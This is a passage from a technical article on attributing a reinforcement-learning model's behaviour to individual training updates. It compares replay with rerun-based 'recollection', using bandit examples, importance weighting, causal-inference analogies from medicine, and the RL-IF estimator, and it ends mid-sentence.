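Their sum, the recollection influence, is about +0.246. The rewarded pull of arm 1 slightly reduced the learner's final preference for arm 1 when measured by replay, but strongly increased it when measured by recollection.

A developer with a single log of this run would compute a replay influence of −0.019 in 97.5% of cases and +0.275 in the rest. Each value correctly describes what the changed learner would do with the log it was computed from.

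Removing the first update leads to the same conclusion. The learner then enters the second round with $p_2 = 1/4$. The table lists the three possible outcomes, each with its probability and the final probability of arm 1.

| Second round | Probability with the first update | Final $p$ with it | Probability without the first update | Final $p$ without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm 1 pays | 0.500 | 0.982 | 0.250 | 0.999 |
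| Arm 0 pays | 0.475 | 0.018 | 0.713 | 0.023 |
| Arm 0 does not pay | 0.025 | 0.500 | 0.038 | 0.250 |

With the first update in place, the expected final probability is 0.512. Replay combines the changed outcomes in the last column with the original probabilities in the second column, which gives 0.517, a rise of about 0.004. Recollection combines the last two columns, which gives 0.275, a fall of 0.237. Someone who wanted the learner to prefer arm 1 would conclude from replay that the first update hardly mattered, but removing it and collecting the data again would reduce the expected probability by almost half.

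The same example shows why the history has to include the first round. If the learner had pulled arm 0 and received a reward, that occurrence would have had an influence of about −0.06 on the final probability of arm 1. Averaging over everything that could have happened in the first round gives a slot-level influence of about +0.02, less than a tenth of the influence of the pull that took place.

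### How much rests on the example

The example proves Rege's Theorem 4, that the signs can differ. The paper's informal explanation of this result is inconsistent with its own update rule. In that explanation, the learner shifts toward the better arm because it pulled the worse one and received no reward, but under the update rule a reward of zero changes nothing. The formal proof concerns a first pull that was rewarded, and it is sound.

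The sign reverses in this bandit only under unusual settings. A second step size of 2 is very large, since one payout at $p = 1/2$ multiplies the odds by about 55. With the other settings unchanged, replay gives a negative value only if the second step size is above 1 and arm 0 pays nearly as often as arm 1. For a step size of 2, arm 0 has to pay more than about 87% of the time.

The difference in size is more robust than the difference in sign. If arm 0 gives a reward only half the time, the replay and recollection influences are both positive, meaning that the first pull helped arm 1, but the replay influence is 0.054 and the recollection influence is 0.253. A developer who ranks many occurrences by replay influence could get every sign right and still put them in the wrong order, because the part of the influence that replay misses may differ between occurrences.

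This example, with two rounds and two arms, is also much simpler than training a language model. It has no tasks to select and no generalization from one kind of task to another, and the learner affects its data only by choosing an arm. The example shows that the definitions alone don't guarantee that replay and recollection agree, but it doesn't show how much they differ in practice.

### Small steps and long runs

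The result that freezing later data does little harm when the learning steps are small is Rege's Theorem 5. It covers the same kind of bandit over any number of rounds. The probability of each arm must stay between some constant $a$ and $1-a$, and no step size may exceed $a/(1-a)$, which is always less than 1. The difference between the recollection influence and the average replay influence is then at most

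$$\frac{L\,(T-t)}{16\,a^3}\; \eta_t \sum_{u=t+1}^{T} \eta_u$$

where $L$ limits how fast the measured behavior can change with $p$. The proof bounds three things and combines them: how much the change in round $t$ can move the learner's later probabilities, how strongly those probabilities affect which arms it pulls, and how far apart different continuations can take the final behavior. The gap is small if any one of them is small enough.

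For a fixed number of rounds, the bound shrinks with the square of the step size, which is faster than the influence shrinks. In the two-round example, cutting the second step size from 2 to 0.1 reduces the gap from 0.258 to 0.027, and cutting it to 0.01 reduces the gap to 0.0027. The recollection influence stays near 0.27 at both smaller step sizes, so replay recovers about 90% of it at 0.1 and about 99% at 0.01.

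The reassurance does not extend to long runs. With a constant step size $\eta$ and $n$ rounds after the occurrence, the bound is

$$\frac{L\,n^2\eta^2}{16\,a^3}$$

so it grows with the square of the number of rounds. Under the same assumptions, the replay influence can never be larger than $L\eta/(4a)$. For $\eta = 0.001$ and $a = 0.1$, the bound on the error overtakes this maximum at the seventh later round. From then on, the theorem permits an error larger than anything replay could report. The real gap may be much smaller, since the proof assumes the worst in every round, but the theorem no longer guarantees it.

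Smaller steps don't solve this, because the learner then needs more of them to learn the same thing. If the number of rounds grows as $1/\eta$, then $n\eta$ stays constant and so does the bound. A rough count suggests that the problem isn't just the result of a loose proof. Each later round can add an amount of order $\eta^2$ to the gap. If about $1/\eta$ rounds push in the same direction, the total is of order $\eta$, the same order as the influence being measured. If their contributions mostly cancel, replay could remain accurate for much longer. Theorem 5 doesn't determine which happens.

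Liu, Tang and colleagues prove a bound for PPO in which the relative gap, in the most favorable case, grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds. But their step sizes shrink in inverse proportion to the number of rounds since the occurrence, so 1,000 rounds of such steps add up to only about 7.5 times the first one. The model and the data it generates therefore change little in the later rounds, and the result does not cover a run that keeps learning at a steady rate.

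The bound also contains $1/a^3$, so it is of little use for rare behavior such as the shortcut in environment B. There, $a$ is at most 0.001, which makes $1/(16a^3)$ at least about 60 million. The step sizes would have to be tiny for the bound to be informative even over a few rounds.

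## When training logs are enough to answer the question

Calculating the recollection effect from an existing log would take much less compute than a new training run for every suspect piece of data. Statisticians call a quantity "identified" if the available data determine it under stated assumptions. Rege proves that replay results don't identify the recollection effect in general. But logs do identify it if the learner affects later data only through a known distribution over its own actions.

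### Two setups that replay cannot tell apart

More replay cannot make up for what replay omits. Rege's Theorem 2 proves this even for the replay oracle, his term for the most information that replay could ever provide. The oracle contains the probability of every possible continuation of the original run and, for each continuation, the final behavior that replay gives at every value of the changed weight. No developer has this much information.

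The proof uses a training process with two rounds, in which the learner's state is a single number $\theta$. The first interaction is always the same, and the learner responds by setting $\theta$ to $w_1 - 1$. In a normal run the weight $w_1$ is 1, so $\theta$ is 0. With a changed weight of $1+\varepsilon$, $\theta$ is $\varepsilon$. The second round produces either a 1 or a 0, and the probability of a 1 is

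$$\sigma(\gamma\theta) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\gamma\theta}}$$

The constant $\gamma$ sets how strongly the second round's data depend on the learner. The learner then copies the outcome into its state, and this final state is the behavior of interest.

In the original run $\theta$ is 0, so a 1 and a 0 are equally likely whatever $\gamma$ is. Replay also doesn't distinguish between values of $\gamma$. If the logged outcome is 1, the final state is 1 for every weight, so the replay influence is zero and setups with different values of $\gamma$ have identical replay oracles. But under recollection the expected final state is $\sigma(\gamma\varepsilon)$, whose derivative at $\varepsilon = 0$ is $\gamma/4$, so the influence is +0.5 for $\gamma = 2$ and −0.5 for $\gamma = -2$. Removing the first update lowers the expected final state from 0.5 to 0.12 when $\gamma = 2$ and raises it to 0.88 when $\gamma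 = -2$.

Repeating the original run a million times would not help, because the learner would enter the second round with $\theta = 0$ every time. A real run passes through many states, but in Rege's model the starting point and the history together determine the learner's state, so the original process never combines the same history with different parameters. To predict what would have happened with different parameters, a developer has to make an assumption, for example that task selection depends on the parameters in the same way throughout training.

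The construction is artificial because the second update erases everything the learner had before. It shows that no formula works for every training process, but it doesn't settle what a developer can do with more knowledge of a particular process.

### Reweighting the log

For the positive result, Rege splits each later round into a task $x$, the model's answer $a$ and a reward $r$, and assumes that their joint probability has the form

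$$D(x \mid \text{history}) \;\cdot\; \pi_\theta(a \mid x) \;\cdot\; P(r \mid x, a, \text{history})$$

The learner's parameters $\theta$ appear only in the middle factor, so Rege calls this the action-only class. In GRPO, $a$ is the whole group of rollouts, and $\pi_\theta(a \mid x)$ is the product of the probabilities of all the tokens the model wrote in them.

Now take one continuation $c$ and divide its probability under the changed learner by its probability under the original learner. The task and reward factors are the same for both, so they cancel and leave a product of policy ratios:

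$$\Lambda_\varepsilon(c) = \prod_{s=t+1}^{T} \frac{\pi_{\theta_s^{\varepsilon}}(a_s \mid x_s)}{\pi_{\theta_s}(a_s \mid x_s)}$$

Here $\theta_s^{\varepsilon}$ are the parameters that the changed learner would have in round $s$ after training on the logged data up to that point. Replay supplies these parameters. Each ratio then measures how much more or less likely the changed learner would have been to write the logged answers. Rege's Theorem 3 states that $Q_\varepsilon(c \mid h) = \Lambda_\varepsilon(c)\, Q_0(c \mid h)$, and therefore

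$$\Psi_\varepsilon(h) = \sum_c Q_0(c \mid h)\, \Lambda_\varepsilon(c)\, B_\varepsilon(h,c)$$

This is importance weighting, which means averaging samples from one distribution with weights that make them represent another.

The two-armed bandit belongs to the action-only class, because the payout rates don't depend on the learner. Without the first update, the probability of pulling arm 1 in the second round is 1/4 instead of 1/2. Logs in which the learner pulled arm 1 therefore get a weight of 0.5, and all others get 1.5. Applying these weights to the three possible outcomes gives

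$$0.5 \times 0.5 \times 0.999 \;+\; 0.475 \times 1.5 \times 0.023 \;+\; 0.025 \times 1.5 \times 0.25 \;\approx\; 0.275$$

which is the recollection result, computed from the original run's probabilities.

*Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Optimization* (2015) used the idea earlier, treating an online learning algorithm as a policy that changes with its own history. It used logs to estimate how many clicks such an algorithm would get when recommending news articles. The analysis assumed that the log records the probability of every action.

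Rege's result has similar requirements. The developer must know the update rule and the action distribution, and must be able to evaluate the behavior of any model that the changed run could produce. The result also requires overlap, meaning that every continuation possible for the changed learner was also possible for the original one. A language model gives every token a positive probability, so overlap holds if the sampler draws from the full distribution. Top-p sampling draws only from the most probable tokens, so it can violate overlap by excluding a token for the original model that it allows for the changed one.

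Even when these conditions hold, the formula averages over all continuations, but a developer usually has only one. A single log of the bandit would give an estimate of 0.50, 0.03 or 0.38, depending on the second pull, instead of the average, 0.275. Estimating the average accurately takes many runs that share the history up to round $t$, and each uses as much compute as a run with the change made. Reweighting therefore saves compute only if the same runs can be used to answer many questions.

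### Four ways of choosing tasks and rewards

The action-only condition allows tasks and rewards to depend on anything in the log, including the model's earlier answers. It requires only that, given the history, they don't depend on the model's parameters.

When a training program uses a fixed task order and scores answers with fixed code, the task and reward factors are known and don't depend on the model, so the probability distribution of later data can be computed in full. A filter such as dynamic sampling complicates this if the log omits the discarded groups. The probability of a surviving group is its ordinary probability divided by the share of groups that pass the filter. That share depends on the model's parameters and isn't in the log. Logging the discarded groups avoids the problem. In *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Li,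 Zhou and Lan (2026) warn of a similar effect when a trainer sets long answers aside to finish later, since the batch is then no longer a plain sample of what the model writes.

A curriculum that uses only logged success rates also meets the condition. Two learners with the same history would have the same chance of getting each task next, whatever their parameters, so the task factors cancel and the developer doesn't need to know them. The weights still account for the shift in tasks. In the example with environments A and B, suppose the developer switches off all updates from A. Logs in which the model often used the shortcut in B then get low weights, and the curriculum chose B more often in those logs.

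Setting an occurrence's weight to zero leaves its rewards in the success rates that the curriculum uses. If the developer also removes them from those rates, the task probabilities no longer cancel. Because the curriculum's rule is known, the developer can still compute the ratio of those probabilities and include it in the product.

Tasks that the model proposes break the condition as written, because the first factor then depends on $\theta$. Rege's Proposition 3 states that if this dependence is unknown, the recollection effect is not identified, even for someone who knows the update rule and the action distribution. The proof reuses the construction with $\gamma$ and treats the outcome of the second round as the next task. But when the model being trained writes the tasks, the dependence is known, because the developer can compute the token probabilities of each proposed task. The developer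 can then count the proposal as part of the model's action and include its token probabilities in the product, provided the log contains every proposal, including the rejected ones. The dependence would be unknown if, for example, an outside contractor privately tested each version of the model and wrote new tasks for its weak points.

If a reward model is retrained on the model's outputs using only logged answers and recorded labels, and the developer can reproduce the retraining exactly, then the history determines the reward model. The reward factors then cancel, as the task factors do with the curriculum. If people labeled answers that the log doesn't contain, the distribution of later rewards is unknown and Proposition 3 applies.

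Overlap can also fail when removing an occurrence also removes it from the reward model's training data. Suppose the new reward model scores a certain answer 0.71 instead of 0.70. The developer can compute this change, but no original run could contain a score of 0.71 for that answer after that history, so no weighting of original runs can represent the changed run. Right-or-wrong rewards are less affected because a small change in the reward model leaves most of them the same.

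### Why a correct formula may be useless

The policy ratios multiply over every token the model generates after the change, and tiny differences add up. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose the logarithm of each token's ratio varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.001, which is a change of about a tenth of a percent in the token's probability. Suppose also that the rest of training contains a billion tokens, for example 100,000 rollouts of 10,000 tokens each. The variance of $\log \Lambda$ is then

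$$10^9 \times 0.001^2 = 1{,}000$$

The effective sample share is the number of equally weighted samples that a weighted set is equivalent to, divided by the size of the set. If the log weights are normally distributed with variance $v$, the share is $e^{-v}$, which here is $e^{-1000}$. It falls below one half after about 693,000 tokens, or 69 of the 100,000 rollouts.

That calculation is somewhat too pessimistic. In *The sample size required in importance sampling*, Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015) prove that under fairly general conditions the number of samples needed is roughly $e^{KL}$, where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average log weight under the distribution one wants to know about. *Beyond exponential tilting* (2026) explains that criteria based on variance can require far more samples, because rare, enormous weights dominate the variance, whereas the divergence averages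 the logarithms of the weights. In the illustration, the divergence is half the variance of the log weight, or 500, so the developer would need about $e^{500}$ training runs, a number with 218 digits.

The conclusion holds even if the tokens aren't independent. To a first approximation, each token's log ratio averages zero given everything before it, so the log ratios of different tokens are uncorrelated and their variances still add. The conclusion depends much more on the assumed size of 0.001. With 0.0001, the total variance is 10, and around 150 runs might be enough. With 0.00001, the weights would all be close to 1.

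The shortcut example gives a similar result without any assumption about tokens. B has 8,000 rollouts, which use the shortcut at a rate of 0.05 with A and 0.001 without it. If we count only whether each rollout uses the shortcut, the divergence is about 0.046 per rollout and 371 in total. Overlap holds because every mixture of shortcuts and honest attempts is possible with or without A. But the developer would have to wait for a run with A that happened to contain about 8 shortcuts instead of about 400.

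In asynchronous training, the copy of the model that writes the rollouts lags behind the copy being trained, and measurements show that the importance weights can deteriorate quickly. Li, Zhou and Lan kept the first copy fixed while they trained the second. For a 1.7-billion-parameter model, the effective sample share of the ratios fell below one half at the 11th training step, even though these were ratios for single tokens. Assuming a normal distribution would have predicted step 14, but the real ratios included more extreme values. *Stable Asynchrony* (2026) reports that the effective sample share of whole answers collapsed when the lag was 10 steps. These experiments compare a model with its own earlier version. Removing one occurrence would probably change the model less at first, but a counterfactual run has far longer to drift from the original.

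Asking about a very small change in weight, instead of full removal, avoids the exponential growth. Rege shows that the correction for the shift in later data is the average of how far the rest of training moves the behavior multiplied by a score. The score is the sum of the rates at which the log probability of each later answer changes with $\varepsilon$. If the log ratios in the illustration grow in proportion to $\varepsilon$, the score has a standard deviation of about 32. If the behavior typically moves by 0.1, estimates from single runs would vary by about 3. Measuring the influence to within 0.01 would then take around 100,000 runs, which is far below $e^{500}$ but still too many to be practical.

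### How well the action distribution is known

The formula also requires the exact probability the model assigned to each token it sampled. Large training systems use one program to generate rollouts and another to compute updates, and the two can assign different probabilities to the same token even with the same parameters. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) gives an example from an 8-billion-parameter model in which the most probable next token differs between the two programs. The paper also introduces a rollout program, VeXact, whose probabilities match the update program's bit for bit, so engineers can remove this obstacle.

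Li, Zhou and Lan measured the discrepancy without such a program. A token's log probability typically differed by about 0.02 when the rollout program used 8-bit numbers, and by less than 0.001 when it used 16-bit numbers. A discrepancy just below 0.001 is still about as large as the whole effect of the removal in the illustration. Some of the discrepancy would cancel in the ratio if it affected both versions of the model equally.

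Trainers already use importance weights to correct for such discrepancies, but those weights can't replace $\Lambda$. They usually apply to one token at a time. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that such a ratio corrects the distribution of the next token given the text so far, but not the distribution of that text. Many trainers also cap the ratios, which stabilizes training but introduces a bias. Attribution needs the uncapped product over all later rounds.

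### The same problem in medicine

Epidemiologists have studied a similar problem for decades. *Causal estimation of time-varying treatments in observational studies* gives the example of HIV care before 2016, when doctors started antiretroviral therapy only after a patient's count of CD4 immune cells had fallen below a threshold. Treatment then raised the count, and both affected the patient's health. This is called treatment-confounder feedback, where a confounder is something that influences both the treatment and the outcome. Rollouts play a similar role in on-policy training, because they influence the policy's updates and those updates influence later rollouts.

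Comparing patients with the same later cell count blocks the part of early therapy's effect that passes through the count, as *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* explains. Replay loses part of the effect in the same way. Comparing these patients can also create misleading differences between the groups, because it selects people by a count that therapy has already influenced. Replay avoids this problem because it selects nothing and feeds the same data to both versions of the learner.

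The g-formula, developed by the epidemiologist James Robins, deals with the feedback by letting the intermediate variable change with the treatment. For early therapy $a_1$, a later cell count $l$, later therapy $a_2$ and a health outcome $Y$, a simple version is

$$E[Y^{a_1,a_2}] = \sum_l P(l \mid a_1)\; E[Y \mid a_1, l, a_2]$$

The left side is the average outcome if everyone received treatments $a_1$ and $a_2$. The factor $P(l \mid a_1)$ is the distribution of cell counts that early therapy $a_1$ produces. $Q_\varepsilon(c \mid h)$ has the same role in the formula for recollection. Conventional regression cannot make this adjustment properly when there is feedback, according to *gfoRmula*, which describes software for the method.

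A changed model makes some later answers more likely than others, but doesn't force any particular one. The closest medical counterpart is a modified treatment policy, which adjusts the treatment a patient would otherwise have received. *Non-parametric causal effects based on longitudinal modified treatment policies* (Díaz, Williams and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of raising daily exercise to 30 minutes for everyone who would have done less and leaving others alone. It also defines a version that draws each treatment at random from a shifted distribution, which is even closer to how a model samples its answers. One of the paper's formulas weights each patient's outcome by a product of ratios, each comparing the new and old probabilities of the treatment received. Theorem 3 has the same form, and Rege presents it as an application of this literature, not as a new foundation for it.

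The overlap condition also applies here, under the name positivity. Díaz and colleagues note that researchers can design a policy to satisfy it, for instance by increasing a dose only where the larger dose also occurs in practice. A developer who wants to know the effect of full removal can't limit the change in this way, because the update rule determines how far the changed model moves.

In other respects the developer is better off than a medical researcher. *PROTECT-Preterm*, a protocol for a study of probiotics in very preterm infants, lists five assumptions behind its use of the g-formula, among them that the researchers measured all relevant confounders and specified their regression models correctly. In training, the prompt, the parameters and the sampler's random draws determine each answer, so a complete log leaves no hidden reason for the model's choice of answer. The developer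 can also compute the probability of each answer, while a medical researcher has to estimate the probability of each treatment. The developer's disadvantage is that a training log is like the record of one patient with a billion decisions, whereas a medical study may follow many patients through a few decisions each.

The sums or integrals in the g-formula usually can't be solved exactly, so analysts fit models of how patients change over time and simulate outcomes under the treatment of interest, as *G-formula with multiple imputation for causal inference with incomplete data* describes. Rege's Theorem 7 gives an exact method for a fully known training process, but it sums over every possible continuation, which is feasible for a small bandit but not for a language model. A developer can instead simulate using the real training process, without fitting a model of it. The developer restores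 the parameters from just before round $t$, trains on that round's logged data with the changed weight, and lets training continue with new rollouts.

The average over several such runs estimates $\Psi_\varepsilon(h)$ without importance weights. The number of runs needed depends on how much the behavior varies between them, not on how unlikely the new data would have been in the original run. If the behavior has a standard deviation of 0.1 across runs, then 100 runs with the change and 100 without would measure the effect with a standard error of 0.014. Those 200 runs are a lot of training, but possible for a small model.

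Rerunning also works when the developer doesn't know the law of later data. In the construction with $\gamma = 2$, reruns without the first update would produce a 1 about 12% of the time instead of 50%, and a developer could observe this without knowing about $\gamma$. The same applies to a complicated curriculum or a retrained reward model, if the developer can run it again. Rerunning is harder with human raters and outside contractors, because they may judge the same answers differently the second time.

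## Separating the effect of an update from the effect of the data it leads to

Rerunning training without an occurrence gives its total effect but doesn't show how it came about. Part of the effect comes through the parameters, because every later update starts from different values. The rest comes through the data, because a model with different parameters generates different rollouts. Liu, Tang and colleagues call these the optimization effect and the sampling effect. If the sampling effect is negligible, a developer can replay the log instead of generating new rollouts. If it is large, cleaning the later data might remove an unwanted behavior even if the occurrence that started it stays in training.

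### Direct and indirect effects

Pearl (2001), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, defined the two kinds of effect in a way that still works when causes interact. In one of his examples, a drug causes headaches, patients take aspirin for them, and the aspirin may change how well the drug works. Let $Z_1$ be the amount of aspirin a patient would take with the drug and $Z_0$ the amount without it. Let $Y_{x,z}$ be the patient's outcome with treatment $x$ (1 for the drug, 0 for no drug) and aspirin intake $z$. The natural direct and indirect effects are

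$$\mathrm{NDE} = E[Y_{1,Z_0}] - E[Y_{0,Z_0}], \qquad \mathrm{NIE} = E[Y_{0,Z_1}] - E[Y_{0,Z_0}]$$

The direct effect is the effect of giving patients the drug but only as much aspirin as they would have taken without it. This predicts whether the drug would still work if its manufacturer eliminated the headaches it causes. The indirect effect is the effect of withholding the drug but giving patients the aspirin it would have led them to take.

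The direct and indirect effects need not add up to the total effect. Pearl describes a patient who takes aspirin only when given a drug, and the drug works for this patient only in combination with aspirin. The natural direct effect is zero, and if aspirin alone does nothing, the indirect effect is zero too, even though the drug cures the patient. Pearl proves that the two effects do add up to the total in linear models. In general, the total effect equals the direct effect of starting the treatment minus the indirect effect of stopping it.

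The mixed outcome $Y_{1,Z_0}$ is hard to observe. To learn how much aspirin a patient takes without the drug, a researcher has to leave the patient untreated, and so cannot also observe that patient under treatment. Pearl shows that researchers can still estimate the average of $Y_{1,Z_0}$ from separate groups of patients, but only if, among patients with the same background characteristics, aspirin intake without the drug is unrelated to how they would respond to any fixed combination of drug and aspirin.

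### The updated policy lies on both paths

For some paths, no such assumption is available. In *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects*, Avin, Shpitser and Pearl (2005) use the example of AZT, an AIDS drug that can cause pneumonia. In their diagram, pneumonia affects survival both directly and through the antibiotics that patients take for it. Suppose a researcher wants to know the effect of AZT if patients got only the antibiotics they would have received without it. The researcher must then use the pneumonia patients would have with AZT to work out the direct effect on survival, but the pneumonia they would have without AZT to determine their antibiotics. Avin and colleagues call a variable in this position a recanting witness, and they prove that even the results of all possible experiments would not identify the effect.

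Their proof compares two imaginary populations, described here in terms of the AZT example. In the first, two thirds of patients get pneumonia only with the drug, and the rest get it only without the drug. In the second, a third always get pneumonia, a third get it only with the drug, and a third never get it. A trial would find the same pneumonia rates in both populations, two thirds with AZT and one third without. But among patients who get pneumonia with AZT, none in the first population would also have had it without AZT, compared with half in the second. The path-specific effect depends on this difference, which a trial can't detect because each patient is observed under only one treatment.

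On-policy training has the same structure. An occurrence changes the policy, and the changed policy is both the starting point for later updates and the source of later rollouts. It is a recanting witness because isolating the optimization effect requires later updates to start from the changed policy while the rollouts come from the unchanged one.

A developer can copy a policy, which a doctor cannot do with a patient. One copy generates rollouts and learns from them as usual, while another copy, with or without the update under study, learns from the same rollouts but generates none. *An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis* (2020) restates questions about direct and indirect effects so that future randomized trials could answer them. With copied models, the developer can run the crossed experiment directly instead of restating the question.

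### Four runs and two orders of subtraction

The copy that learns and the copy that generates the later rollouts can each have the update or lack it, which gives four runs. In the original run, a model with the update learns from its own later rollouts. In recollection, a model without the update learns from its own later rollouts. In replay, a model without the update learns from the original log. For the fourth run, the developer saves the log from recollection and trains the model with the update on it.

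The example of environments A and B shows how the four results can differ. Suppose the trainer finishes A before starting B. The model then enters B with a 0.05 probability of using the shortcut, or 0.001 if it skipped A. As before, suppose B's log contains 337 groups that teach the shortcut if the model that generated it had trained on A, and 8 if it had not. Suppose also that each of these groups adds 0.02 to the log-odds of the shortcut in any model trained on it.

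| Run | Learner trained on A? | Writer of B's rollouts trained on A? | Final shortcut rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Yes | Yes | 97.8% |
| Replay | No | Yes | 45.8% |
| Original learner, recollected data | Yes | No | 5.8% |
| Recollection | No | No | 0.1% |

Removing A lowers the rate by 97.7 percentage points. If we first remove A's updates and then change the data, the updates account for 52.0 points and the data for 45.7. If we reverse the order, the data account for 92.0 points and the updates for 5.7. Both splits are arithmetically correct, but they differ because A's updates and B's data each have a larger effect when the other is present.

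*Graphical models for mediation analysis* (2018) distinguishes "pure" from "total" path-specific effects, and combines the pure effect along some paths with the total effect along the others to get the whole effect. A developer could also report the interaction as a separate number. Here the two effects measured from the original run sum to 144.0 points, 46.3 more than the total.

In this example, the interaction comes entirely from measuring behavior as a rate. On the log-odds scale, A's updates contribute 3.96 and the change in B's data contributes 6.58, whichever is counted first. The split also depends heavily on how much the model learns from B. If each group added 0.03 instead of 0.02, replay would lower the rate by only about 4 points, because a model that had never seen A could learn the shortcut from B's log alone.

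A developer who knows what they plan to change doesn't have to choose an order. If they will retrain on the stored rollouts without A, they need the replay result, 45.8%. If they want to keep A but can clean up the rollouts in B, they need the result for the original learner trained on the recollected data, 5.8%. Neither case requires knowing what share of the 97.7 points belongs to the updates.

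The order in which the update and the data are changed can even affect the sign of an effect. In Rege's two-round bandit, the learner's expected final probability of pulling arm 1 is 0.512 in the original run, 0.517 in replay and 0.275 in recollection. The missing run, which keeps the first update but draws the second pull from the learner without it, gives 0.277. Removing the first update therefore raises the probability by about 0.004 if the data stay the same, but lowers it by about 0.002 if the data have already changed. Changing the data lowers the probability by 0.235 if the update is still in place and by 0.241 if it has been removed, so the larger effect is similar in both orders here.

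When the change in an occurrence's weight is very small, the order does not matter. The interaction is then roughly the product of two small changes, so it vanishes faster than either of them. This is why the two terms in Rege's decomposition add up exactly. Deleting an environment is usually too large a change for the interaction to be negligible.

### Learning from another agent's data

A model in a crossed run learns from rollouts it didn't generate, which can itself cause problems. Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021) studied this using pairs of game-playing agents in *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They took the idea from a 1963 psychology experiment by Held and Hein, who coupled two young animals so that both saw the same things but only one controlled where they went. Only the animal in control developed adequate vision.

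In the "tandem" version of the experiment, an active agent learns to play Atari games as usual. A passive agent with the same design but different initial parameters trains on exactly the same batches in the same order. Across 57 games, the passive agent generally did much worse. After 100 million steps, the two agents preferred different moves in more than 75% of situations on average.

The "forked" version is closer to a crossed run because both agents start with identical parameters. Ostrovski and colleagues trained an agent for a while, then made two copies. They froze one and had it keep playing, and trained the other on the frozen copy's games. Except in the easiest games, the trained copy quickly got worse, although it started out playing well and the data came from its earlier policy.

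These agents estimate the value of every possible move and choose the move with the highest estimate. The data contain few examples of moves the active agent rarely makes, so the passive agent can overestimate such a move and never correct the error. An agent that collects its own data will try the move and correct its estimate. The results fit this explanation. When 10–20% of the passive agent's data came from its own play, the gap shrank substantially, and at 50% it disappeared. Extra training on the active agent's data made the passive agent worse.

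Later work supports parts of this account. *An Empirical Study of Implicit Regularization in Deep Offline RL* (2022) again finds, with both optimizers it tried, that passive agents tend to underperform and that their internal representations have lower rank, meaning fewer independent directions. *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn* (2022) shows that a single update on 32 recorded steps can change an agent's preferred move in a significant share of all situations. The paper takes this as support for the idea that errors spread to situations outside the batch unless self-generated data correct them. *Offline vs. Online Learning in Model-based RL* (2025) applies the tandem design to agents that learn a model of their surroundings, and adds a passive agent that has access to all the active agent's data from the start.

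Replay turns the changed model into a passive learner. If the model does badly, the developer may mistake the effect of the mismatch between learner and data for the effect of the removed occurrence. A reasonable control would be to remove an unrelated occurrence that moves the parameters about as far and check whether the model does equally badly under replay.

The failure may be much milder for language models. GRPO doesn't choose answers by comparing estimated values of untried ones, so it lacks the main mechanism behind the Atari result. *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* (2026) trained five language models on mathematics with only four rounds of data collection in 4,096 updates, so the models learned from rollouts written up to about a thousand updates earlier. The paper exploits GRPO's tolerance for such old data, although its method also modifies GRPO's cap and blocks some updates with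 negative advantages. It reports each run's best checkpoint, which would hide a later decline. The rollouts also come from earlier versions of the same model, whereas in a long crossed run the model writing the rollouts and the model learning from them could drift further apart.

The schedule in that experiment also limits how the sampling effect can arise. An occurrence from the first collection can change later data at only three points, and one from the last collection can't change any later data. However, each new collection would reflect the drift accumulated over a thousand updates.

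### Estimating both effects without retraining

*RL-IF*, the paper by Liu, Tang and colleagues, estimates both effects from a single run. The estimand, which they call RL-LOO, is the change in a measure $f$ of the final model when one occurrence is removed and later rollouts change accordingly:

$$\text{RL-LOO}(z) = f(\tilde\theta_T) - f(\theta_T)$$

Here $\theta_T$ are the original run's final parameters and $\tilde\theta_T$ are the final parameters after the removal. In the experiments, $f$ is the negative of a proxy for the final policy's expected reward, so a negative value means that removing the occurrence would help. *Non-Local Data Attribution for On-policy Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an earlier workshop paper from the group, kept the later rollouts fixed, so it measured only the optimization effect.

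RL-IF, the estimator, asks how the parameters would shift if the occurrence received slightly less weight. Training consists of rounds. In each round the current policy collects a set of records, and the optimizer takes $M$ steps on batches of $b$ records. Let $\Delta_t^{(j)}$ be the shift after step $j$ of round $t$, per unit of removed weight. It begins where the occurrence $z$ was used, in step $l$ of round $k$, as

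$$\Delta_k^{(l)} = \frac{\eta_k}{b}\, \nabla \ell(\theta_k^{(l-1)}, z)$$

where $\eta_k$ is the step size and $\ell$ the training loss. This undoes the occurrence's own contribution to the update. In every later round, each step changes the shift according to

$$\Delta_t^{(j)} = O_t^{(j)}\, \Delta_t^{(j-1)} + S_t^{(j)}\, \Delta_t^{(0)}$$

The paper calls the two matrices $A$ and $B$. They appear here as $O$ for optimization and $S$ for sampling, to keep them apart from the two environments. Their definitions are

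$$O_t^{(j)} = I - \frac{\eta_t}{b} H_t^{(j)}, \qquad S_t^{(j)} = -\frac{\eta_t}{b} \sum_{x} \nabla \ell(\theta_t^{(j-1)}, x)\; \nabla \log P_t(x \mid \theta_t)^\top$$

$H$ is the sum of the second derivatives of the loss over the batch. If the loss curves upward like a bowl, two models that start slightly apart get closer when they train on the same data, so $O$ shrinks the shift between them. The matrix $S$ is applied to the shift at the start of the round, because the parameters at that point determine the data. For each record $x$, the last factor gives how much more or less likely the shifted policy was to produce it, and the loss gradient gives the update it causes. The records are fixed for the rest of round $k$, so only $O$ applies.

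The RL-IF score is the product of the shift at the end of training and the gradient of $f$. A single backward pass through the saved run can compute the scores of all occurrences in the run. Leaving out $S$ gives the simpler estimator RL-IF-opt, which ignores the sampling effect.

With one parameter and one step per round, the two matrices are single numbers. Suppose the optimization term $O$ is 0.8 and the sampling term $S$ is 0.05. After ten later rounds, the optimization effect alone leaves $0.8^{10}$, or 11%, of the initial shift, while both effects together leave $0.85^{10}$, or 20%. The sampling term is one sixteenth the size of the optimization term, yet it nearly doubles the shift that remains. With $S = -0.05$, only 6% would remain.

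### A bound that depends on shrinking steps

Theorem 3.1 in *RL-IF* limits how far the two estimators can drift apart. It assumes that loss gradients are no larger than $G$, that the loss has curvature of at most $\Lambda$, and that a constant $L$ limits how sensitively the data distribution responds to the parameters. The step size must fall in inverse proportion to the number of rounds since the occurrence, $\eta_t = \eta_0 / (M(t-k))$, with $\eta_0\Lambda < 1$. After $n$ later rounds, the gap between the accumulated effect with sampling and without it is then at most

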